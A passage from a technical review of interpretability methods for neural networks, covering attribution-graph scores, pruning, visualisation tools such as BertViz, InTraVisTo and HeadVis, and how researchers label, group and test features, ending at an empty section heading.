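Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes a researcher could interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of both. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence on the logit. Replacement is the fraction of end-to-end influence that travels from the tokens to the logit entirely through features. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

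Adding an error node to the five-edge graph shows how the scores differ. Let it feed F1 with a weight of 2, so that F1's total input is 10 and the error's share is 0.2. The error's influence on L is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The tokens supply the rest, so the replacement score is 0.85. For completeness, L and F2 have no error in their direct inputs and F1 has 20%. With weights of 1 for L, 0.75 for F1 and 0.25 for F2, the average is

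(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1) / 2 = 0.925

Completeness is higher because L receives most of its input from F1, and completeness counts all of that input as explained even though part of F1's own input is unexplained. Replacement traces the influence all the way back and subtracts the part that began in an error.

On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with ten million features each:

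| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The gap in replacement is much larger than the gap in completeness, and path length probably explains most of the difference. Suppose errors supply a fifth of the input at every node. Then 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence along a two-step path is free of errors, compared with 0.8⁴ = 0.41 along a four-step path. These figures are close to the measured scores, and graphs built with cross-layer transcoders do have shorter paths. Cross-layer transcoders can therefore get a much better replacement score with hardly any improvement at the typical node. Neither score measures whether the original model also takes so few steps.

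Averages over a larger set of prompts show the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains. Better training also raises the scores. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. They fixed the total number of active features for each token, but the split between layers was learned during training. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, received more. Their transcoder left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the usual design, and its graphs had higher completeness and replacement scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement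 of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

A graph can have a high replacement score and still be unreadable. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a score of exactly 1, because the neurons reproduce the MLP without error. That graph would be far too large to read and would have all the ambiguities of neurons. A fair comparison between neurons and transcoders has to use the same number of active units for both. When they did this on 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 active units, one family of public transcoders for Gemma models scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features did not.

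The scores are also hard to compare between prompts of different lengths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* measured them on unpruned graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both scores rose with length. The cause is unknown. For example, longer conversations might spread the computation over more features, which would not mean the features explained any one step better.

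The scores in the tables also don't apply to the small diagrams that usually appear in papers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the output these hand-picked subgraphs account for, because the subgraphs leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem in an arithmetic prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adapts the scores to this case by counting only influence that passes through the features in the subgraph's groups. Before grouping, its software keeps the smallest set of features with 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700.

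### When the full graph is too large to compute

Pruning normally starts from a complete graph, which can take a lot of compute to build. Finding each node's incoming edges takes a backward pass, so the compute grows with the number of active features and therefore with the length of the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit easily in memory.

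To find influential features without computing the whole graph, the software starts at the logits and works backwards. It finds the logits' incoming edges, estimates which of the nodes at the other end have the most influence, finds the incoming edges of those, and updates its estimates. It repeats this until it has explored a chosen number of nodes, treating those it has not yet explored as errors. The search can miss a feature whose influence only becomes apparent through unexplored nodes.

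This approach is essential for image generators, which have many more positions than a short text prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that turns random noise into an image over several steps, guided by a text prompt. The model processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions in separate streams that interact through attention. The model produces no next-token logit, so each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position and one step. A graph took about 40 minutes to build on one high-end graphics processor, even with a limit of 1,000 backward passes.

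Mazur and colleagues then merged all the copies of the same feature at different positions into one node, adding up their edges. They also merged the errors within each layer and the inputs within each stream. Finally, they pruned the graph. The table gives median sizes for 51 graphs that explain an image feature and 35 that explain a text feature.

| Stage | Nodes (image feature) | Edges (image feature) | Nodes (text feature) | Edges (text feature) |
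|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

For image features, merging positions removed more nodes than pruning did. Merging preserves the sum of the edges, but a feature that increases the target at one position and decreases it at another may have a merged edge close to zero. Mazur and colleagues keep a map of where each feature is active, which recovers the positions but not the effects that cancelled out.

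The graphs for text features are smaller than those for image features before pruning, but larger afterwards. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to influence being concentrated in a few image features but spread more evenly over text features, so more text features are needed to reach 80%. A fixed threshold therefore doesn't produce graphs of a fixed size. The researchers apply the 80% and 98% thresholds to each stream separately, because a joint ranking could remove whole layers of one stream.

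*DifFRACT* exempts error nodes from pruning, so the unexplained part remains visible. Pruning still increased the average error in the sum of the target's incoming edges, from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. The error before pruning arose mainly because the software had already dropped very weak edges. Exploring more nodes, by raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 backward passes, doubled the size of the pruned graphs on 30 test cases but only slightly improved their agreement with the effects of removing features from the model.

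### Other ways to get a small graph

A simpler rule keeps an edge only if its strength at the node it enters exceeds a threshold. The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to draw Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, and lets the user adjust the threshold and watch the graph grow or shrink. Once the search reaches a minor node, the rule keeps any strong edge into it, even if that edge has a tiny effect on the prediction. The rule can also drop a node that matters through many weak edges, whereas the influence matrix would add those edges up.

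Hao and colleagues reduced the graph to a tree. They added up the attribution scores of all the heads in a layer and kept only connections with more than 0.4 of that layer's highest score. Their aim was to make the total score as large as possible while paying a penalty for each edge:

total score of the chosen edges − λ × number of edges

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Searching every combination would take too long, so they used a greedy method. It begins with the word that has the highest total score for its links to other words, then works down through the layers and adds a connection whenever it joins a word already in the tree to one that is not. Words that never join are left out. At the end, every word in the tree also gets a link to the special position from which BERT makes its classification.

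In the tree for a film review that begins "seldom has a movie so closely", information from the first part of the sentence collects at "has" and information from the later part at "spirit", before both reach "matched". The tree is easy to read, but apart from links to the final position, each word can pass information to only one other word. In the five-edge example, a tree could keep the link from T2 to either F1 or F2, but not both, so it could not show a token that helps an answer by one route and hurts it by another.

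All these methods start with a dense network and then discard most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They still pruned these models to isolate the parts needed for simple hand-made tasks, but the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar training loss. The remaining edges are the model's own weights, so there is no replacement model that might work differently. However, at a given size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results on using sparse models to explain existing dense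 ones were preliminary.

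## Which kinds of picture are used, and what does each show well?

Researchers mainly use five kinds of picture. Layered graphs show routes from input to output, and lines between tokens show where an attention head reads. Heatmaps show how a value changes across layers and positions, and Sankey diagrams show how a total divides. Plots of one unit over many inputs show what that unit usually does. *Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization in Natural Language Generation Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys 78 papers and lists further forms, such as bar charts and coloured text, but these don't show connections between parts.

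### Layered graphs

Most layered graphs of a language model place token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A vertical line then stays at one token position, and a slanted line shows attention moving information from one position to another.

The LM Transparency Tool from Tufanov and colleagues is a typical example. Each position has two circles per layer, which show the residual stream after the attention heads and after the MLP. Green lines stand for attention and purple squares for MLPs. A user clicks a triangle above a position to see the routes that lead to its prediction.

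Clicking a green line shows which head is mostly responsible for it, along with that head's attention map and a map of how much it contributed from each token. The attention weights at each position always add up to 1, while the contributions add up to the head's importance at that step. A head that attends to many tokens but adds little to the residual stream will therefore have a full attention map and an almost empty contribution map.

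Clicking a circle lists the tokens that score highest for its vector, a method researchers call the logit lens. The tool computes the scores by multiplying the vector by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into logits. It can do the same for the output of one head or neuron, in which case the highest-scoring tokens are those the part promotes and the lowest-scoring are those it suppresses.

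*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) shows the computation at one position in GPT-2 as a graph that runs from left to right, with separate nodes for queries, keys, heads and individual neurons. Each node's label is the top token of its vocabulary reading, and its colour shows how highly the model's final prediction ranks in that reading. Hovering over a node shows more tokens and the probability of a chosen one. The width of a line represents an attention weight, a neuron's activation or the length of a vector, depending on what the line connects, so widths are comparable only between lines of the same kind.

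For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the graph of one attention block has two dominant heads. One reads as "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other as "cities". The probability of "Tokyo", as read from the stream, rises from below 1% before the block to 25% after it. A reader can quickly form the hypothesis that one head supplies the country, the other supplies the type of place, and together they produce the capital.

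The labels can also mislead. Katz and Belinkov drew the graph for a sentence about Mary and John that GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". In layer 10, the attention block's output reads as "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%. After the model adds that output to the residual stream, the reading is "Mary" at almost 93%. The conversion from logits to probabilities is non-linear, so the readings of two vectors don't add up to the reading of their sum. A node's label is a clue to what the node contains, but it may not show how the node affects the answer.

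To keep the graph small, VISIT shows only the strongest attention weights and the most active neurons. Katz and Belinkov warn that the neurons it leaves out may matter too. They also found that some neurons are active for almost any prompt. Each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium has at least one neuron that ranks among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. A graph that selects neurons by activation will keep showing these neurons, although their vocabulary readings are unusually close to uniform, which suggests that they have little effect on the prediction.

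In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) had already built a layered graph for each class of image that the classifier InceptionV1 recognises. They called it an attribution graph, six years before Ameisen and colleagues used the term for a graph of a single prompt. Its nodes are channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each image, Summit records the most active channels and, for each channel, the five in the previous layer that influence it most. The thickness of a line represents the number of images in the class for which that connection was recorded. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking the nodes of a network, then helps to select which channels to draw.

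The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, with inputs from channels for scales, people and fish. The model had apparently learned that people often hold tench in photographs. A visualisation based on a single image would be less likely to reveal this, because the user couldn't tell whether the hands mattered for the whole class.

However, combining images can produce paths that no single image used. If channel A strongly influences B only in one half of the images, and B strongly influences C only in the other half, the graph still contains a path from A through B to C. Line thickness also reflects how often a connection ranked highly, not how strong it was.

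### Lines between tokens

The simplest picture of attention shows the tokens in two columns joined by lines. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source tool that offers this picture and two others.

The attention-head view draws lines from each token in the left column to the tokens it attends to in the right column. A heavier line means a larger attention weight, and the colour identifies the head. Some patterns are easy to see, such as a head in which every word attends to the word before it. Vig also used this view to look for gender bias in GPT-2 small. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head attends strongly from "She" to "nurse", but from "He" it attends more to "doctor". This makes the head a plausible source of bias, but the lines don't show whether it affects what the model writes next. Testing that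 would take an intervention.

The model view shrinks each head's pattern to a thumbnail and arranges the thumbnails in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 patterns for every input. The thumbnails are too small to read word by word, but their overall shape is visible. For example, when the input is two sentences, heads that connect them have a cross-hatched pattern. A user can pick out these heads and enlarge them.

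The neuron view breaks down the calculation of attention weights into the query vector, the key vectors, the products of their matching entries, the sums of those products, and the final weights. Positive values are blue and negative values are orange. Vig examined a head in GPT-2 whose attention fades with distance. Its query vectors were nearly the same for every token after the first, which suggests that the head largely ignores content. A few entries accounted for most of the fading.

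All three views show attention weights, so they have the weaknesses described in the section on connection strength. Some of their lines also probably carry nothing useful. In some of Vig's pictures, much of the attention goes to the first token. Vig considers this likely to be null attention, which a head produces when nothing in the input is relevant to it.

### Heatmaps and grids

A heatmap is a grid of coloured cells. It can show a value for every layer and position without crossing lines, so it works well for finding the layer where something first appears.

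*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that combines a heatmap with a Sankey diagram. In the heatmap, each column is a token position and each row is a layer. Each cell contains the top token of the vocabulary reading at that point, coloured by that token's probability. The user can also colour the cells by how uncertain the reading is, or by how much the attention heads or the MLP contributed.

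In GPT-2, the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. Mistral and Llama models use two different matrices. Early layers tend to give clearer readings with the input matrix, and late layers with the output matrix. By default, InTraVisTo blends the two:

W(l) = (1 − l/L)·W_in + (l/L)·W_out

where l is the layer, L is the number of layers, and W_in is the input matrix after swapping its rows and columns. The model itself never uses this blend, and another choice of matrix can put a different word in the cell.

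Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse the number 13843234. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. In the heatmap, the wrong digit becomes clearly the most likely prediction about one layer later than the correct digits do, and with a lower probability. When they switched the heatmap to show only the MLPs' outputs, an 8 appeared in the fourth layer from the top. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output.

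A grid can also show the network's weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) draw a small square for each pair of channels in an image classifier, showing how the weights between them vary with position. They place these squares side by side, with a picture of what each channel responds to. This makes it easy to compare a family of similar units, such as curve detectors.

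A pale or empty cell in such a grid can hide strong effects. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond when fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture can therefore excite a boundary detector through one intermediate unit and inhibit it through another. If a researcher multiplies the weights of the two layers to get the overall connection, these effects cancel and the cell looks almost blank. Voss and colleagues suggest checking the derivative on particular examples, where only one of the two cases may apply.

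### Sankey diagrams

A Sankey diagram shows flows as bands whose widths represent amounts. The bands can split and merge, but their combined width stays the same across the diagram. It suits quantities that are neither created nor destroyed along the way, such as the money in a budget.

In *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, Halnaut, Giot and colleagues (2020) used an image classifier's test images as such a quantity. They ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through a small network and, at each layer, grouped the images that the layer processed in similar ways. A band is a set of images of the same digit that move together from one group to the next. Every image belongs to exactly one group in each layer, so the band widths always add up to 10,000.

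The diagram shows where the network tells the digits apart. The 1s and 7s separate early. The network separates 0s from 6s with the help of the second convolutional layer, and 4s from 9s at the first dense layer, close to the end. A network trained on digits produced 99 groups when tested on pictures of clothes, compared with 37 for digits.

The method is limited because it needs a distinct colour for every class and can't draw networks whose layers branch. The groups also depend on how the software measures similarity, and in the last layer they did not quite match the network's predictions.

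InTraVisTo uses a Sankey diagram for something less tangible, the share of a prediction that each part of a transformer contributed. It starts with the whole flow at the top and divides it on the way down. The attention heads and the MLP at a given position receive these shares:

share(attention) = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖x‖)

share(MLP) = ‖m‖ / (‖m‖ + ‖x′‖)

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, a is what the attention heads add, x′ is x + a, and m is what the MLP adds to x′. The double bars now mean the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

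Suppose a flow of 100 arrives at the top of a layer, where m has length 1 and x′ has length 4. The MLP receives 1/5 of the flow, or 20, and the other 80 goes directly to x′. The MLP's input came from x′, so its 20 goes there too, and the flow at x′ is 100 again. If a has length 1 and x has length 3, the attention heads receive 25 and the other 75 continues down the stream. The tool then divides the 25 according to the attention weights, averaged over the heads. If 0.6 of the attention went to an earlier token and 0.4 stayed at the present one, the earlier token receives 15 and the present one 10. In the layer below, the present position has a flow of 85 and the earlier one has 15, so the total is still 100.

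In general, the flow that reaches position j in the layer below is

flow(x, j) = (1 − share(attention, j))·flow(x′, j) + Σ α(i, j)·flow(attention, i)

where α(i, j) is the average attention weight that position i gives to position j, and the sum runs over every position i that reads from j. As an alternative to vector length, the tool can give more of the flow to parts whose vocabulary readings resemble the result.

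In the digit example, the MLP that produced the 8 had a flow of 1.7%, while the other contributions in that layer were at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct digit had slightly too little weight. The difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, since the rule is only an approximation.

They then replaced the "3" component of the stream with an "8". The model now put the two digits in the right order, but wrote an extra 3 at the end. (The caption to their figure omits the extra digit, but the readings in the figure include it.) The experiment shows that putting an 8 into the stream at that point can correct the swap, but not that the original error happened because the MLP's band was too narrow.

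### When a Sankey diagram misleads

The total in InTraVisTo stays constant because the rule always divides it into shares, but quantities inside the transformer need not stay constant.

One problem is that a component's share doesn't show whether it strengthens or weakens the stream. Suppose the stream is (6, 0) and the MLP adds (2, 0). The MLP's share is 2/8, or 25%. If it adds (−2, 0) instead, its share is still 25%, although it now weakens the stream. A reader who sees the MLP's band merge into the stream will naturally assume that the MLP strengthened it.

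Signed edges in other graphs cause the same difficulty, because no choice of positive widths preserves both the individual effects and their total. The earlier feature has inputs of 5, 3 and −7, which add up to 1. Bands drawn with absolute values would have a combined width of 15, and leaving out the negative edge would still give a width of 8.

Shares also hide growth, as they do in pruning. If the vectors in the stream become five times as long between two layers, the diagram has the same total width at both. The diagram also doesn't show when a small signal has a large effect. Suppose an attention head writes a short vector, and a later MLP responds to it by writing a long one. The MLP gets a wide band, but the rule then returns that flow to the stream and divides it in proportion to vector length, so the head that triggered the response gets only a narrow band.

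The river analogy also wrongly suggests that information gets used up. Water that flows into one branch is no longer available to another, but ten attention heads can all read the same vector in full. A band between two parts may therefore be narrow because the diagram divides the flow among many components, even if each of them read the full vector.

A Sankey diagram is safest when its widths represent counts, as in the work of Halnaut and colleagues. It can also show shares, as long as the reader knows that the widths are shares of an assigned total and that a wide band may represent opposition.

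Some pictures look like Sankey diagrams but follow other rules. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced AEVis, a tool for studying why slight noise can make an image classifier mistake one thing for another. The extended version, published under the same title in 2020, draws three curves through the network, for example one for a normal panda, one for a normal monkey, and one for a panda that the classifier mistakes for a monkey because of the noise. The curves have constant width, and the distance between two of them shows how much the sets of channels that matter for those images differ. The noisy panda's curve can start near the normal panda's and end near the monkey's, which helps the user find the layers where the error develops.

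These distances depend on how the software selects the channels. For a picture of a deer, it found two equally good sets, each with a different channel that detects a deer's head. Two similar images could therefore appear to take different paths by chance. The 2020 version reduces this problem by favouring channels that the images share, so some of the closeness between the curves comes from the method.

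### One unit over many inputs

Pictures of a single prompt can't show whether a part of the network behaves the same way on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that shows what an attention head does across a broad sample of text. The user starts with a scatter plot where each dot is a head and the axes can be any of several measurements. Selecting a head brings up passages grouped by how strongly it attends, with each token coloured by its largest attention weight. Hovering over a token shows which tokens it attends to.

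HeadVis can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. It splits the head's output in a similar way. This lets the user investigate why a head attends to something and what it then copies, which a line between two tokens doesn't show.

Luger and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One is a version of an induction head. A simpler induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, but this one matched sounds in a poem. It attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before. The feature pairs explain the match, since one feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line and the other represents a line break after an "ee" sound.

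Another head, already known for measuring the width of a line of text, did three unrelated things on the broader sample. It attends from a line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. To check that these were separate behaviours, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects long vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. When the researchers tried every year in one fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from either the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

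The other two heads were harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that one of them selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of that head's strongest examples contained such a question. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

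The fourth head attends to things that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to a feature at that position rather than to the word "a", so a reader could not have learned this from a line drawn to the word.

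HeadVis is most useful for generating hypotheses about a head. The clusters can be misleading because the directions with the most variation may have little effect on attention. Luger and colleagues also studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they could have missed behaviour that depends on competition between tokens, such as a head attending to one kind of word only when another kind is absent. The open-source version includes a demonstration on every head of Gemma 3 1B but lacks some of the internal tool's features, including the option to type in a new sentence.

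### Width, colour and crossing lines

Readers judge some visual cues more accurately than others. In 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill found that people comparing quantities in charts judged positions along a common scale more accurately than lengths or angles. Cleveland and McGill ranked colour and shading lower still, but did not test them in those experiments. In 1997, Helen Purchase asked people questions about small graphs, such as how many steps separated two nodes, and found that crossing lines caused more difficulty than bent lines or a lack of symmetry.

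Neither study used pictures of neural networks, and the papers on VISIT, BertViz, InTraVisTo and HeadVis rely on case studies without measuring how accurately people read the diagrams. The older results suggest caution about fine comparisons. In a Sankey diagram 1,000 pixels wide, bands of 1.7% and 1.8% differ by one pixel. Brunello and colleagues could compare these bands only because InTraVisTo shows the percentages when the user hovers over a block. Showing only the strongest connections reduces the number of crossings, but readers can't see how much the hidden ones add up to.

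The meaning of colour also varies between tools, so readers have to check each tool's key. Colours identify heads in BertViz's attention-head view, positive and negative values in its neuron view, and the rank of the predicted token in VISIT.

| Form | Data shown | Best use | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered graph | Parts as nodes, their connections as lines, and layers in order | Finding possible routes from input to output | The pruning rule may hide important parts, and a node's label may differ from its effect |
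| Lines between tokens | Attention weights of one or more heads | Seeing where a head reads on one input | A thick line may carry nothing that affects the output |
| Heatmap or grid | One value for each layer and position, or for each pair of units | Finding when a token or signal appears | Opposite effects can cancel and leave a cell blank |
| Sankey diagram | Counts, or shares of a fixed total | Following a quantity that splits and merges without changing in total | It hides suppression and growth |
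| One unit over many inputs | Examples and measurements for one head or feature | Checking whether a unit does the same thing on other text | A few clear examples may not represent the rest, and none of them shows an effect on the output |

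## How does a researcher read an attribution graph?

A researcher reads an attribution graph backwards, from the predicted token to the prompt, and labels the features along the strongest routes. The researcher then combines similar features into groups, draws a small diagram of how the groups affect one another, and tests the diagram by changing feature values in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues follow these steps for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG".

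### From the output back to the prompt

The researcher starts at the node for the output token. This model's tokens are in lower case, with a special token that works like a Caps Lock key, so the output is really the single token "dag". The model therefore has to predict all three letters at once, and the graph should show where each one came from.

Clicking a node in the interface lists the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes most to. The inputs to the token "dag" include late features that promote it, which the researchers label "say DAG". These receive input from features that promote particular letters in particular positions. An underscore in a label stands for any letter, so "say D_" promotes a D followed by something else, "say _A" promotes an A in second place, and "say DA_" promotes both letters together. Those features receive input from features active on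 the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which receive input from the tokens themselves. The reader pins each node worth keeping, which adds it to a smaller graph in a separate pane.

The result has three main parallel paths, one for each letter. They are not completely separate, since "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed "say DA_".

The word features are active at the words, and the letter features are active at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads must therefore have moved information from the words to that position, where MLPs then amplified it.

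"National" has hardly any influence on the answer in the graph, probably because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. The word's initial is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to write it again. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph omits such effects, and a reader who forgot this might conclude that the model doesn't use the word.

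The three paths also don't explain why the model writes an acronym at all. Other features are partly responsible for that. One group is active when the text is inside an acronym, another responds to an N at the start of one, and both raise the score of "dag".

### Labelling features by hand

People write the labels. When a user selects a feature, the interface shows passages from public text datasets, highlighted to show how active the feature is on each token. These include the passages that activate the feature most strongly and others ranging from that level down to almost no activity. The interface also lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses through its direct connection to the logits. These lists are usually more informative for features in later layers.

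The easiest features to label are near the two ends of the network. Many early features are active on one word or a few closely related words, and many late ones promote a particular word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. To label them, Ameisen and colleagues may combine the example texts, the promoted tokens and the feature's connections to other features. But if a researcher decides that a feature means "say D_" partly because "Digital" feeds it, the edge between them is no longer independent support for that label.

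Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by software, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong, and arithmetic gave the researchers an unusual chance to find their own mistakes, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through a model and record exactly when each feature was active. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, based only on what came next in example texts. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but not to other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

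Most concepts have no such complete test. A model may have dozens of features related to refusing a request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect these to be much harder to tell apart. They still found that imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure. In the acronym graph, for example, a reader can be slightly wrong about what a "Digital" feature means and still see that it leads to the letter D.

### Grouping features into supernodes

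Three features are active on "Digital" in this prompt, and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. All three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers combine them into one supernode. Otherwise, the diagram would show three nearly identical routes, each of which would look weaker than the combined route.

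Transcoders often divide a concept more finely than the researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, as a general "say during" feature would have been. Larger transcoders made the problem worse, because their features were less general. Different members of a supernode may therefore be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

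There is no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

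Some features in a supernode look out of place on their own. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for "Michael Jordan" and for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept this feature because it plays the same role as the others on this prompt. A supernode's label therefore describes what its features do together on one prompt, and some of them may do quite different things on other prompts.

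The diagram also needs a strength for each connection between supernodes. For each feature in the receiving supernode, the formula adds up the shares of its input that come from the sending supernode, then averages these totals across the receiving supernode. The average appears to give more weight to features that take more of their input from outside their own supernode.

Suppose the receiving group has two features. The first gets 0.4 of its input from the sending group and none from its own group, so its weight in the average is 1. The second gets 0.1 from the sending group and half from the first feature, so its weight is 0.5. The strength of the connection is

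(1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.3

An ordinary average would be 0.25. The second feature counts for less because much of its activity repeats the activity of the first.

The formula sums over the sending group but averages over the receiving one. Moving another "Digital" feature into the sending group would therefore strengthen the line to "say D_", even though the model had not changed. The thickness of a line depends partly on how the researcher grouped the features.

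### Testing the acronym diagram

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Digital" features by multiplying their activations by −1. Multiplying by 0 would have turned the features off. Reversing "Analytics" and "Group" in the same way also weakened the features for their initials. "Say DA_" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicted.

However, suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the score of "dag". The effect was larger when Ameisen and colleagues changed the factor to −5, so the first result did not show that "say _A" is unimportant or that the graph is wrong. They say the effect at −1 was small because the "say _A" supernode contains only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and because it influences the answer indirectly, through "say DA_".

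A simplified case shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose every feature adds 1 to the value of a later node.

| Features in the group | Factor | Contribution before | Contribution after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 6 | −6 | 12 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | −5 | 6 |

The same factor is a much weaker test of a small group than of a large one. Even at a factor of −5, changing the single feature has only half the effect of reversing all six. Real features have edges of different strengths, so a researcher can't predict the factor needed from the number of features alone.

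A large factor also makes the result harder to interpret. Multiplying by −5 gives the feature a negative activation, which no prompt could produce. The experiment shows that "say _A" can influence the answer in the predicted direction, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc. They often had to use negative multiples because turning features off didn't change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the mechanism shown in the graph is correct.

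The researcher also has to choose which layers to change, because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them. Within the chosen range, Ameisen and colleagues set the MLP outputs to values calculated in advance, so later features in that range can't respond to the change. The features for "Analytics" mostly act through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and above. If the range includes those layers, it begins to block the route the experiment is supposed to test. As the range extends further, the effect on the score should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

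For each supernode, the researchers chose the end of the range that lowered the score of "dag" the most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it means the published effect is the most favourable one they found. The effect on the final score is still more informative than the effect on the next group of features, because the experiment's design nearly guarantees the latter.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut that skips "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas"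 features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Replacing one concept with another is a more demanding test than suppressing one. Almost any serious disruption might stop a model from outputting "Austin", but it would be unlikely to make the model output "Sacramento", the capital of California. The acronym experiments only suppressed features, so they are weaker evidence than a successful replacement would have been.

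### Tools for outside researchers

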